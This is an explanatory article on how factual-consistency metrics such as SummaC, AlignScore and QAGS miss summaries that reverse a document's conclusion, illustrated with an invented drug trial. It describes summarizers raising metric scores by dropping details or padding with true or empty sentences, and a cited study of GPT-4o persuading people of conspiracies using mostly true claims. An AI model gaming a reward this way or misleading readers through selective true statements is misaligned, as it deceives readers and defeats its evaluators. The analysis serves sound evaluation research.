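# Why Factual-Consistency Metrics Miss Summaries That Reverse a Document's Conclusion

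## How supported sentences can add up to the opposite conclusion

In automatic summarization, a summary is factually consistent if its source document supports its content, whether or not that content is true. Programs that write summaries often add claims that the document contradicts or doesn't contain, and since the late 2010s researchers have built programs called factual-consistency metrics to catch them. Most of these metrics split a summary into pieces, check whether the document supports each piece, and average the results. A summary can pass every check and still lead readers to the opposite of the document's conclusion.

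Consistency is different from accuracy. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a summary that is accurate but inconsistent because it adds correct background knowledge missing from the document. Conversely, a summary that repeats a document's mistake is consistent but inaccurate.

### A trial of drug X

The following report is invented, and so are the drug and the figures.

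- **D1.** The trial compared drug X with placebo in 400 heart-failure patients.
- **D2.** In the first month, patients on X were less breathless.
- **D3.** Before the trial, the manufacturer had said that X should become standard treatment.
- **D4.** Walking distance rose by 30 metres at one month.
- **D5.** By one year the difference had gone.
- **D6.** 24 of 200 patients died on X and 12 of 200 on placebo.
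- **D7.** The authors conclude that X should not be used.

Now take three summaries of it.

- **F**, a faithful one, consists of D1, D6 and D7.
- **R1** consists of D1, D2 and D4.
- **R2** is R1 plus one more sentence: "X should become standard treatment."

R1 and R2 both have a reversed conclusion, meaning a main conclusion, stated or suggested, that is the opposite of the source's. One sentence in R2 states it, while R1 implies it without recommending the drug. R1 omits that the death rate was 12% on X and 6% on placebo, so a reader who learns only that patients breathed more easily and walked farther will probably conclude that X is worth taking.

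### From sentences to a score

The basic tool is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. D6 entails "More patients died on X than on placebo," contradicts "Nobody died on X," and is neutral towards "X is cheap." A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it.

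These models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and Laban and colleagues found in pilot experiments that the models fail on documents of 50 sentences or more. This is one reason metrics split a summary into units. A unit may be a sentence, a question with its answer, or an atomic fact, which is a short statement of one piece of information ("12 patients on placebo died"). A claim-level metric scores each unit separately against the source and then combines the scores. The simplest version of SummaC, Laban and colleagues' method, scores each summary sentence against the document sentence that best supports it and then averages those scores.

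Every sentence of R1 appears word for word in the report, so a claim-level metric that makes no mistakes gives it a perfect score. It also gives F a perfect score.

Researchers test a metric by running it on texts that people have already labelled correct or incorrect. They often report the AUC-ROC, which is the probability that the metric scores a random correct text above a random incorrect one. Suppose two correct summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 75%. In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues (2022) prefer this figure to correlations computed across whole systems, because those correlations give little information about whether a metric can judge a single text. On a benchmark of pairs like F and R1, a perfect claim-level metric would produce only ties. Each tie counts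 as half a correct ranking, so the metric's AUC-ROC would be 50%, the same as chance, even though it judged every claim correctly.

### What people do with the scores

The most familiar use of factual-consistency scores is to rank summarizers by their average scores on the same documents. Scores can also help decide whether to accept or reject a single output. *TRUE* lists among their uses filtering out inconsistent outputs and filtering training data. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a recent example from dialogue fact-checking, in which a program rewrites a colloquial claim in plainer language and the system keeps the original unless entailment, contradiction and similarity scores favour the rewrite.

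Metrics have more influence when they are used in training, because the summarizer learns from them. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had a model write two similar summaries of each document and scored both with SummaC and a sentence-similarity metric. They kept the pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary, then trained the model towards that one. On a set of news articles, this raised the score of BART, an older summarization model, from 61.9 to 86.6 on AlignScore, another claim-level metric. But when ChatGPT compared overall quality, it preferred the summaries of the ordinary fine-tuned models in seven of eight comparisons. Ye and colleagues examined ChatGPT's reasons and found that their own summaries had dropped details, which lowers the risk of inconsistency.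 *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can also raise a reward built on atomic facts by giving less detail. Leaving out details is very different from reversing a conclusion, but such a score does not distinguish dropping D4 from dropping D6.

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, give a full example of a claim-level factuality reward, and theirs does try to penalize omissions. Their model writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o first extracts a list of reference claims from the conversation, then extracts the claims of each candidate note. Precision P is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails. Recall R is the share of the reference claims that the note entails. Leaving aside a tiny constant in the denominator, the reward is

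10 × 2PR / (P + R).

The model writes three notes per conversation, and training makes the notes with above-average rewards more likely. On the test set, F1 (the fraction in the formula) rose from 0.73 to 0.78, and both precision and recall improved.

For the trial report, with D1 to D7 as the seven reference claims, F and R1 both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/7, so this formula gives both a reward of 6. Training on this reward would therefore not move the model from R1 towards F. R2 gets a slightly lower reward, about 5.5, provided that the checker rejects its last sentence.

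Other recent rewards behave similarly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives one point for each correct claim and subtracts a small fixed amount for every claim, so F and R1 receive the same total. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) scores each sentence by its best-matching piece of evidence, with a severe penalty for contradictions, and averages the scores. The penalty does not affect R1 because R1 contains no contradictions.

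### Four routes to a reversal

R1 works by **selecting** facts, keeping the early benefits and leaving out the deaths. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of how language models disregard the truth, calls this paltering when it is deliberate, but a summarizer can do it unintentionally. The best count comes from *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), which collected 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. Of these, 79 (4.9%) misled readers through biased selection or a wrong overall impression, with no other fault. For instance, one summary about a steak-eating contest could lead readers to believe that the football players and wrestlers had won. It is unknown how many of the 79 fully reverse the article's conclusion.

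**Reordering** changes what seems to have led to what. Moving D3 to the end of R1 and dropping the words "before the trial" makes the manufacturer's old opinion look like a response to the results. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from true events in a false order, though it tests distorted stories rather than reversed conclusions.

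**Merging different referents** requires no change of wording. In the report, "the difference" in D5 is the early benefit. If a summary puts D5 directly after D6, it reads: "24 of 200 patients died on X and 12 of 200 on placebo. By one year the difference had gone." The excess deaths then seem to have disappeared. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of error, where a word refers to one thing in the document and another in the summary, in 3.9% of their summaries. One summary used "That's why" to attribute an Indian army clean-up of Mount Everest to most climbers' failure to reach the top, when the article had attributed it to the climbers' rubbish.

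**Dropping an attribution** turns somebody's opinion into the document's own claim, as in R2. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test, which is to put "According to" and the source's name in front of the sentence. "According to the trial report, the manufacturer had said that X should become standard treatment" is right, but "According to the trial report, X should become standard treatment" is wrong.

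*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides some evidence on how current language models select and order facts. In 160 scenarios, 12 model configurations received three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, once with a neutral instruction and once with an institutional goal such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included; the largest shift was equivalent to one fact in about eleven scenarios. It changed the order more, with favourable facts coming first in up to 17 percentage points more of the pairings, and the wording tilted towards the goal in every model.

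That result may understate how selective summaries are. A model given six short facts can report all six, whereas the news summaries in Ye and colleagues' training data average 23 words for articles of about 430, so they must leave out nearly everything. The six facts also have no conclusion of their own, so JANUS cannot show a conclusion being reversed.

### Why stated and implied reversals need different detectors

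R2 contains a unit that misstates its source. If a metric passes that unit, perhaps because the same words occur in D3, it makes an error that a better NLI model might correct. Averaging is a second weakness, since one bad sentence among four still leaves a score of 75%, but a stricter rule for combining the scores would fix that.

Every verdict on R1 is already correct. A claim-level score has the form g(v₁, v₂, v₃), where each v is the verdict on one unit and g is any rule for combining them. F and R1 both score g(1, 1, 1), so neither a different g nor better verdicts can separate them. A detector has to use something outside the list of verdicts, such as the relative importance of what the summary omits or the conclusion a reader would draw from the whole summary.

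Data from Zhang and colleagues give this limited support. They compared five existing metrics with their human labels, and no metric had a Pearson correlation above 0.11 with the misleading label, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The low correlations may partly reflect disagreement over the label itself. At least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79, even after seeing each other's answers. It is easier for two people to agree on whether a sentence is in a document than on what impression a text leaves.

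In an experiment reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories in conversation with people who were unsure about them. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.55 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories across the studies false, but only 5.9% of the model's substantive claims under that instruction. This is limited evidence about summaries, because the few false claims may account for some of the effect and the model, unlike a summarizer, was told to persuade. Still, it suggests that mostly true statements don't reliably prevent readers from reaching a false conclusion.

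### Is R1 inconsistent?

Some researchers require only that the source support each piece of information in a summary. By that definition R1 is consistent, and its fault lies in coverage, the share of the source's important content that a summary retains. Others require the summary as a whole to convey what the source conveys, which makes R1 inconsistent.

Honovich and colleagues lean towards the first answer. They note that a subset of a source text may well be consistent with it, and for two of the datasets in *TRUE* they count a summary as consistent when all its sentences are. The practical case for this is strong, because annotators can check support against a text, and developers can see whether consistency or coverage failed when the two are kept separate. Even Zhang and colleagues, who class misleading summaries as "broad unfaithfulness", grant that they could be put in a separate,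 less severe category.

R1 passes under Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition, which applies the "According to" test to the literal meaning of one sentence at a time. It would almost certainly fail under their instructions to annotators, which concern the whole output and do not count an output "missing important context" as fully attributable.

Measuring coverage does not reliably catch these reversals. F and R1 each leave out four of the seven sentences, so counting the sentences kept cannot distinguish them. Counting doesn't help with the other routes either. A summary that kept all seven sentences but moved D5 after D6 would have complete coverage and still suggest that the excess deaths went away. The narrow definition can in principle handle that case if the checker reads each sentence in its place in the summary, where "the difference" now means the difference in deaths and the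 claim is unsupported. R2 fails under either definition. The remaining dispute is mainly about selection, along with reorderings that only hint at a cause. For selection, anyone who prefers the narrow definition needs a second measure alongside the consistency score, and it must give D6 and D7 more weight than D2 and D4.

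## SummaC and AlignScore: scoring each sentence by its best match

SummaC (2021) and AlignScore (2023) are claim-level metrics that score each summary sentence by the document passage that best supports it, then average the scores. That formula determines most of what they can and can't detect. The rest depends on how well the underlying models judge a single sentence, which two later stress tests examined.

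### Why SummaC splits both texts

An NLI model can miss an unsupported sentence in a summary when it is used in the obvious way, with the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the document has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which has no support in the document. The model still gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the summary.

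SummaC instead pairs every document sentence with every summary sentence and runs the NLI model on each pair. Laban and colleagues call the resulting table of entailment probabilities the NLI pair matrix. For their example it looks like this:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
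| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The problem is now easy to see, because nothing in the last column rises above 0.04.

The simpler version of the metric, SummaC-ZS, has no trained parameters of its own (ZS stands for "zero-shot"). It takes the highest value in each column and then the mean of those values. If E_ij is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

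(1/N) × Σ_j max_i E_ij.

In the example this is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence the score would be 0.985.

The public code for SummaC includes a similar example in which the unsupported sentence is a conclusion. The document describes a region of Mars as a possible landing site with strange surface features that may be glaciers. The summary reports the features and then adds, "This makes Arcadia Planitia ideal for future missions." Laban and colleagues list a SummaC-ZS score of 0.582 for this summary and 0.877 without the last sentence. The document doesn't say that the site is unsuitable, so the conclusion is invented rather than reversed, but the score is correctly lower when it is included.

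Splitting the document causes problems when a summary sentence combines facts from several places. For example, neither D4 nor D6 alone entails "Patients on X walked farther at first, but more of them died," which is probably the most useful sentence anyone could write about the trial. Laban and colleagues recognise this problem and tried using blocks of two neighbouring sentences, but accuracy barely changed. Larger blocks help only when the relevant facts are close together. SummaC-ZS can therefore give a low score to a sentence that weighs benefit against harm and a top score to one that reports only the benefit.

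Splitting the document also helped less as NLI models improved. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. With an NLI model trained on a general collection of sentence pairs, splitting both texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a stronger model, also trained on fact-verification data, SummaC-ZS scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

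*Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared more combinations on the same benchmark. Pairs of sentences gave 75.1%. Using the document (up to 500 tokens, which are words or parts of words) as the premise for one summary sentence at a time gave 76.4%, and entering both texts whole gave 72.3%. These figures come from English news and from NLI models that newer ones have since surpassed, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from splitting the summary.

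### Replacing the maximum with a histogram

SummaC-ZS keeps only the highest NLI score for each summary sentence, so a single falsely high score can determine the result. In a document of 50 sentences, each summary sentence has 50 chances of getting one. Laban and colleagues designed a second version, SummaC-Conv, to rely less on such outliers.

SummaC-Conv starts from the same matrix and turns each column into a histogram. With five bins of width 0.2 (the actual metric uses 50 bins), the first column above becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 because it has two values under 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The third column becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small trained layer weights the bins to turn each histogram into one number, and SummaC-Conv averages these numbers over the summary. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 document-summary pairs, with the inconsistent summaries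 produced by rules such as negating a sentence.

On their benchmark, SummaC-Conv reached 74.4% against 72.1% for SummaC-ZS. In the Mars example it gave 0.536 with the invented conclusion and 0.709 without.

A histogram records how many document sentences support a claim and how strongly, but not which ones. Equally strong support from the document's conclusion and from a passing remark therefore falls into the same bin.

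### What follows from taking the maximum and then the mean

Reordering the summary's sentences doesn't change the score, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Moving D5 after D6 therefore doesn't lower a summary's score, even though it makes the excess deaths seem to disappear. SummaC-Conv also handles each sentence separately before averaging, so order doesn't affect its score either. The MontageLie benchmark tests this kind of change.

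Deleting sentences from a fully supported summary leaves it fully supported and can even raise its score. If a summary has N sentences and a mean score of m, removing a sentence that scores s changes the mean by (m − s) / (N − 1), which is positive whenever s is below average. Suppose a summary consists of D1, D2, D4 and D6, and the first three score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. The NLI model is less confident about the death figures in D6 and gives it 0.85. The summary scores 0.93, but it would score 0.96 without D6. Training a summarizer on this score therefore rewards leaving out details that the NLI model has difficulty verifying, which is consistent with the loss of detail that Ye and colleagues found after using SummaC in training.

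A document sentence affects the score only if it is the best match for a sentence in the summary. Removing D5, D6 and D7 from the trial report leaves R1's SummaC-ZS score unchanged, even though the shortened report never mentions a death.

A false sentence lowers the score by at most 1/N, however important it is. The table below applies this to the drug X summaries, with assumed values. The three copied sentences in F and in R1 score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. R2's last sentence, "X should become standard treatment," is scored in two cases, one where the NLI model rejects it and one where the model wrongly accepts D3 as support. The last row describes a longer summary with one false conclusion.

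| Summary | Sentence scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| R1 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| R2, last sentence rejected | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| R2, D3 accepted as support | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| Ten sentences, one of them false | nine at 0.96, one at 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

A user has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a verdict. With a cut-off of 0.8, R2 fails if the NLI model correctly rejects its conclusion, but the ten-sentence summary passes even though the model correctly rejected its conclusion too. With these values, a false conclusion fails a summary of five sentences (0.78) but not one of six (0.81). A writer, or a model in training, could therefore get a false conclusion past the metric by adding true sentences.

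### What the minimum and the contradiction score repair

The simplest remedy for dilution is to score a summary by its lowest sentence score instead of the mean. The last column of the table shows that this catches the false conclusion however long the summary is, provided the NLI model gives that sentence a low score.

The drawback is that one mistake by the NLI model can now give a good summary a low score. If the model wrongly fails 5% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, then about 40% of fully supported ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one failure. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the minimum gave 68.8% balanced accuracy and the mean gave 72.1%. The gap isn't always that large. In results listed by Glover and colleagues, one version of SentLI, a similar metric, scored 73.5% with the minimum and 73.3% with the mean. For finding reversed conclusions, it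 would be better still to show the user every sentence's score. SummaC-ZS already computes these scores, so a reader could see a 0.04 next to the recommendation without relying on an average.

Another remedy is to use the contradiction probability, since D7 says X should not be used and R2 says it should be standard. SummaC normally uses only the entailment probability, but Laban and colleagues also tried giving SummaC-Conv the contradiction probability. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0% with their main NLI model, but rose by 0.4 and 1.0 points with two other models.

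These small differences obscure where contradiction enters the calculation. Glover and colleagues found that the public SummaC code by default subtracts contradiction from entailment for each pair of sentences, although the paper describes using entailment alone. The scores for the Mars example also suggest this subtraction. Three times 0.582 minus twice 0.877 is −0.008, so the invented conclusion must have scored slightly below zero, which is impossible for a probability.

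Subtracting contradiction from entailment does little to lower R2's score when D3 appears to support it. Suppose R2's last sentence scores 0.90 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction against D3, but 0.01 for entailment and 0.97 for contradiction against D7. The differences are 0.88 and −0.96. SummaC-ZS keeps the maximum, 0.88, and discards the comparison with D7, which states the document's conclusion. On the benchmark, subtraction also reduced the performance of sentence-pair scoring from 75.1% with entailment alone to 69.0%.

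A metric can use the contradiction only if taking the maximum doesn't discard it. One way to keep it is to separately record the highest contradiction probability for each summary sentence, which would be 0.97 here. A variant of SentLI instead selects the document sentences with the highest entailment and the highest contradiction probabilities for each summary sentence, joins them into one premise, and runs the NLI model again. The premise would then include both D3 and D7, giving a good model what it needs to reject the claim. With scores averaged over sentences, this variant scored 73.3% on the benchmark, the same as ordinary SentLI. That result is little evidence about reversals, because it is an average over all kinds of errors in news summaries.

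None of these changes helps with R1, whose lowest sentence score is 0.95, the same as F's. Even D7 doesn't contradict R1, because D7 advises against the drug without denying that the early benefits occurred.

Going back to scoring whole texts wouldn't catch R1 either, even with a perfect NLI model. If a document entails each of three sentences, it also entails the three together. Selective summaries pass because entailment requires the document to support the summary but doesn't require the summary to include anything in particular. Scoring whole texts could help with the misplaced D5, because the model would read it after the sentence about deaths. Splitting therefore partly explains why merged referents are missed, but not why selection is missed.

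### AlignScore: larger passages and a model trained for the task

AlignScore keeps the same two operations and changes what goes into them. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the document into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, and split the summary into sentences.
2. Run a trained alignment model on every combination of a chunk and a summary sentence. The model estimates the probability that the chunk supports the sentence.
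3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability over all chunks.
4. Take the mean over the summary's sentences.

The alignment model starts from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. It was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase and summarization. Each example becomes a context, a claim and a label for how well they match. AlignScore therefore learned from longer contexts and more kinds of text than a typical NLI model does. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AlignScore had an AUC-ROC of 82.9% on five datasets from the SummaC benchmark, compared with 80.5% for SummaC-Conv. On summaries into which a language model had inserted errors, AlignScore scored 80.6% and SummaC-Conv 59.6%. These results compare models from 2021 and 2023, so they don't show how either would rank among today's checkers.

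A larger chunk could reveal a dropped attribution in two situations. In one, the attribution is in a neighbouring sentence. Suppose the report had said: "Before the trial, the manufacturer set out its view. X should become standard treatment." The second sentence, taken alone, matches the end of R2 word for word and therefore entails it, so SummaC-ZS would give R2's recommendation the highest score even with a flawless NLI model. A 350-token chunk would usually include the sentence about the manufacturer as well.

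The other situation is when the chunk also contains the document's real conclusion. The whole drug X report fits into one chunk, so the alignment model would compare R2's recommendation with a text that includes both D3 and D7. A full journal article might mention the manufacturer's view in the introduction and give its conclusion thousands of words later. The two would then be in different chunks, and the maximum would keep only the higher-scoring chunk's score. In both situations, a larger chunk helps only if the model uses the extra context correctly.

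AlignScore's chunks add context only from the document. It still scores each summary sentence separately, so it compares "By one year the difference had gone" with the report without considering the sentence about deaths that now precedes it in the summary. The consequences derived for SummaC-ZS therefore apply to AlignScore too.

Wang and colleagues set out to improve how AlignScore scores single sentences, and they give two examples of its errors. It gave 0.99 to a correct sentence about Napoleon's wife Marie Louise, and still gave 0.97 after they changed her name to "Mari Louze". A sentence giving the height of a mountain range as "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but only 0.02 without the comma. In a five-sentence summary, removing that comma would lower the overall score by 0.19, as much as replacing a supported sentence with a fabricated conclusion.

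LIM-RA, a version of AlignScore, uses a different base model, about a tenth as much training data after cleaning, and extra examples with altered names and numbers. It raised the average AUC-ROC over four benchmarks from 79.6% to 83.1%. On altered names alone, AUC-ROC rose from 64.3% to 84.8%. LIM-RA still takes the maximum over chunks and the mean over sentences, so its better sentence scores help with R2 but don't change R1.

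Researchers still average sentence scores, even with models newer than those averaging was designed for. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025), a study of long summaries, tested MiniCheck, a model for checking short statements against a document. MiniCheck did poorly when given a long summary all at once, so the researchers scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores.

### A stress test with corrections and empty phrases

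The worked examples above assume that a supported sentence scores near 1 and an unsupported one near 0. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether scores follow meaning in this way. They compared six metrics: SummaC-Conv; AlignScore; MiniCheck; QuestEval, which uses questions and answers; UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text; and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a consistency score.

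They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the ratio of document length to summary length. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier labelled it correctly with reasonable confidence, hard if the classifier labelled it wrongly with fairly high confidence, and medium if the classifier was uncertain. All six metrics had their highest AUC-ROC on the easy summaries and did much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv already fell sharply on the medium ones.

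Some of that decline follows from how the hard group is defined. It contains summaries whose surface features predict the wrong label, so any metric that relies partly on word overlap will do worse on them. Summaries that humans mislabeled will also tend to fall in this group. The result still matters for reversals, because a summary that selectively copies true sentences has excellent surface features.

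Ramprasad and Wallace tested this more directly, using summaries that people had labelled inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They compared how these corrections affected each metric's scores with the effect of harmless edits by a GPT-4 model, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric's scores should rise after corrections and barely change after harmless edits. SummaC-Conv scored corrected summaries no higher, and QuestEval showed no meaningful gain. AlignScore did respond to corrections, but it was also overly sensitive to harmless edits. For every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, adding a true but irrelevant source sentence to an inconsistent summary often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error.

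That last effect is expected when sentence scores are averaged. If R2 gained a sentence that scored 0.97, its mean would rise from 0.73 to 0.78, even though the false recommendation would still be there.

Ramprasad and Wallace then tested phrases that contain no information. They built one, the fragment "the document discusses", from word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. Another was a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the original summaries on SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. The gain was often larger than the difference between summaries by small language models and much larger ones.

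In an example Ramprasad and Wallace chose for illustration, SummaC-Conv gave a score of 0.26 to a sentence about the number of people in critical condition. The assertion of agreement scored 0.99 alone, and the two together scored 0.85. Averaging the two separate scores would give about 0.63, so dilution explains only part of the rise from 0.26.

GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six. It consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and the added phrases hardly changed its scores. Its weakness was that it tended to rely on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on Wikipedia-style articles altered to support a false claim. Each article came with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was true but unsupported by it. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate.

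### A stress test on long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied similar edits to summaries of science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. The average input ranged from about 5,200 tokens for the stories to over 16,000 for the papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep it factually consistent. They then scored the results with six metrics, including AlignScore and both versions of SummaC.

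To handle long documents, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the document sentences most similar to each summary sentence, along with the sentences around them. As before, they took each summary sentence's highest score over these snippets, then averaged those scores over the summary.

The court judgments produced the largest swings. These are the mean scores for five of the metrics under four of the edits:

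| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Reworded with negations | Made more concise | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14, while the false conclusion in the ten-sentence example above lowered the mean by only 0.09. A change of wording could therefore affect the AlignScore of a judgment's summary more than a reversed verdict would. On the stories and the scientific papers, however, paraphrasing changed AlignScore by no more than 0.02.

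The negation results need more caution. MiniCheck and UniEval scores fell steeply on all three datasets when GPT-4o rewrote statements with logically equivalent negations. Such rewrites are easy to get wrong, and Mujahid and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check every edit by hand. If some edits changed the meaning, a lower score was correct for those. Ramprasad and Wallace found that harmless negations also affected the same two metrics in their shorter texts, which makes a real weakness more likely.

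Adding an unrelated source sentence to the summaries raised the SummaC-ZS score on the judgments from 0.38 to 0.48. In a summary of about five sentences, averaging in one sentence that scores near 1 would be enough to produce that rise. MiniCheck's score was the exception, falling from 0.84 to 0.78.

Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much of the surrounding text went into each snippet. On the judgments, AlignScore gave the original summaries 0.36 when it compared each summary sentence with single document sentences, 0.52 with one neighbour on either side, and 0.64 with two. SummaC-ZS rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. AlignScore evidently uses context, which it would need to catch a dropped attribution. But these summaries had no human labels, so the higher scores could reflect better evidence or more lenient scoring.

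Both stress tests used edits that either preserve a summary's meaning or correct a false statement. Neither included summaries that mislead through true sentences, so they don't directly test how the metrics treat something like R1. A related result comes from the long-document test, where Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar each summary sentence was to the whole document. A high value usually means a general statement that condenses many passages, while a low value means a specific detail. On the judgments, and to a lesser extent on the stories, most metrics gave lower scores to the general statements, and AlignScore's drop was among the sharpest. Many metrics showed the opposite pattern on the scientific papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same claims.

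A document's main conclusion is often a general statement of this kind. If it scores below the details around it, leaving it out raises the summary's average score.

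## Question-answering checkers: QAGS, QuestEval and QAFactEval

Question-answering checkers divide a summary into questions and answers instead of sentences. If the summary and the document give the same answer to a question, the checker counts that part of the summary as supported. This can expose a wrong name or number in an otherwise accurate sentence. But most of these checkers generate their questions from the summary, so they don't check for anything it leaves out.

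### How QAGS works

QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, has four steps:

1. A language-processing program finds named entities and noun phrases in the summary, and QAGS takes ten of them as candidate answers.
2. A question generator reads the summary and writes questions that each candidate would answer. QAGS filters these and keeps 20.
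3. A question-answering model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the document. It can also reply that the text contains no answer.
4. QAGS compares each pair of answers by the words they share, then averages the results.

Step 4 compares the answers using F1, calculated over words. If one answer is "400" and the other is "400 heart-failure patients", they share one word, which is all of the first answer and a third of the second. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5.

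Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed nearly the same procedure in *FEQA*, but their metric compares the document's answer directly with the phrase taken from the summary. Given "Sally was born in 1958", it would hide the year, generate the question "When was Sally born?" and check whether the document also gives 1958.

For R1, the selective summary of the drug X trial, the questions might look like this:

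| Question | Answer from R1 | Answer from the report |
|---|---|---|
| What did the trial compare with placebo? | drug X | drug X |
| How many heart-failure patients took part? | 400 | 400 |
| When were patients on X less breathless? | the first month | the first month |
| By how much did walking distance rise? | 30 metres | 30 metres |

Every answer matches, so R1 gets a perfect score, and no question concerns the deaths.

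### A formula that rewards subsets

With T for the source document and S for the summary, the quantity that QAGS estimates is

E_{q ~ p(q|S)} [ sim( p(a|q,T), p(a|q,S) ) ].

Here p(q|S) is the probability of question q given the summary S, and p(a|q,T) and p(a|q,S) are the probabilities of answer a given the document T and given the summary. The function sim measures how similar the two sets of answers are, and E is the average over questions.

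Wang, Cho and Lewis note that this expression is highest when the summary contains a subset of the document's information, so that both texts answer every question the same way. They add that copying the whole document would trivially achieve this. R1 also achieves it, using only three sentences. The questions are generated only from the summary, through p(q|S), so the deaths in D6 could affect R1's score only by confusing the question-answering model.

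They also recommend using QAGS alongside other metrics because it doesn't measure how much of the document a summary covers, and they expect summarizers that copy sentences to get nearly perfect scores. Zhang and colleagues' 79 misleading summaries all came from systems that copy, so QAGS would probably rate most of them highly.

Real scores contain noise that the formula leaves out. In a manual check of 400 question-and-answer sets for one-sentence news summaries, Wang, Cho and Lewis found that the question-answering model answered incorrectly from the article 32.5% of the time. Such errors might lower R1's score, but they could also lower F's.

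The experiments that established these metrics could not have revealed the problem with R1. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a 0.55 correlation with human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best older metric. But the annotators judged one summary sentence at a time and had instructions to mark copies of article sentences as consistent. Durmus and colleagues left copied sentences out of their human evaluation because such sentences are very likely to be faithful.

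### Why the verdict is seldom the answer

Restricting answers to names and noun phrases causes another problem, even when a summary states a conclusion. In "The authors conclude that X should not be used", the noun phrases are "the authors" and "X", which lead to questions such as "Who concludes that X should not be used?" and "What should not be used?" The verdict is in the questions and is never the answer. A checker that asked "Should doctors use X?" would need to accept "no", which is not a phrase in the report.

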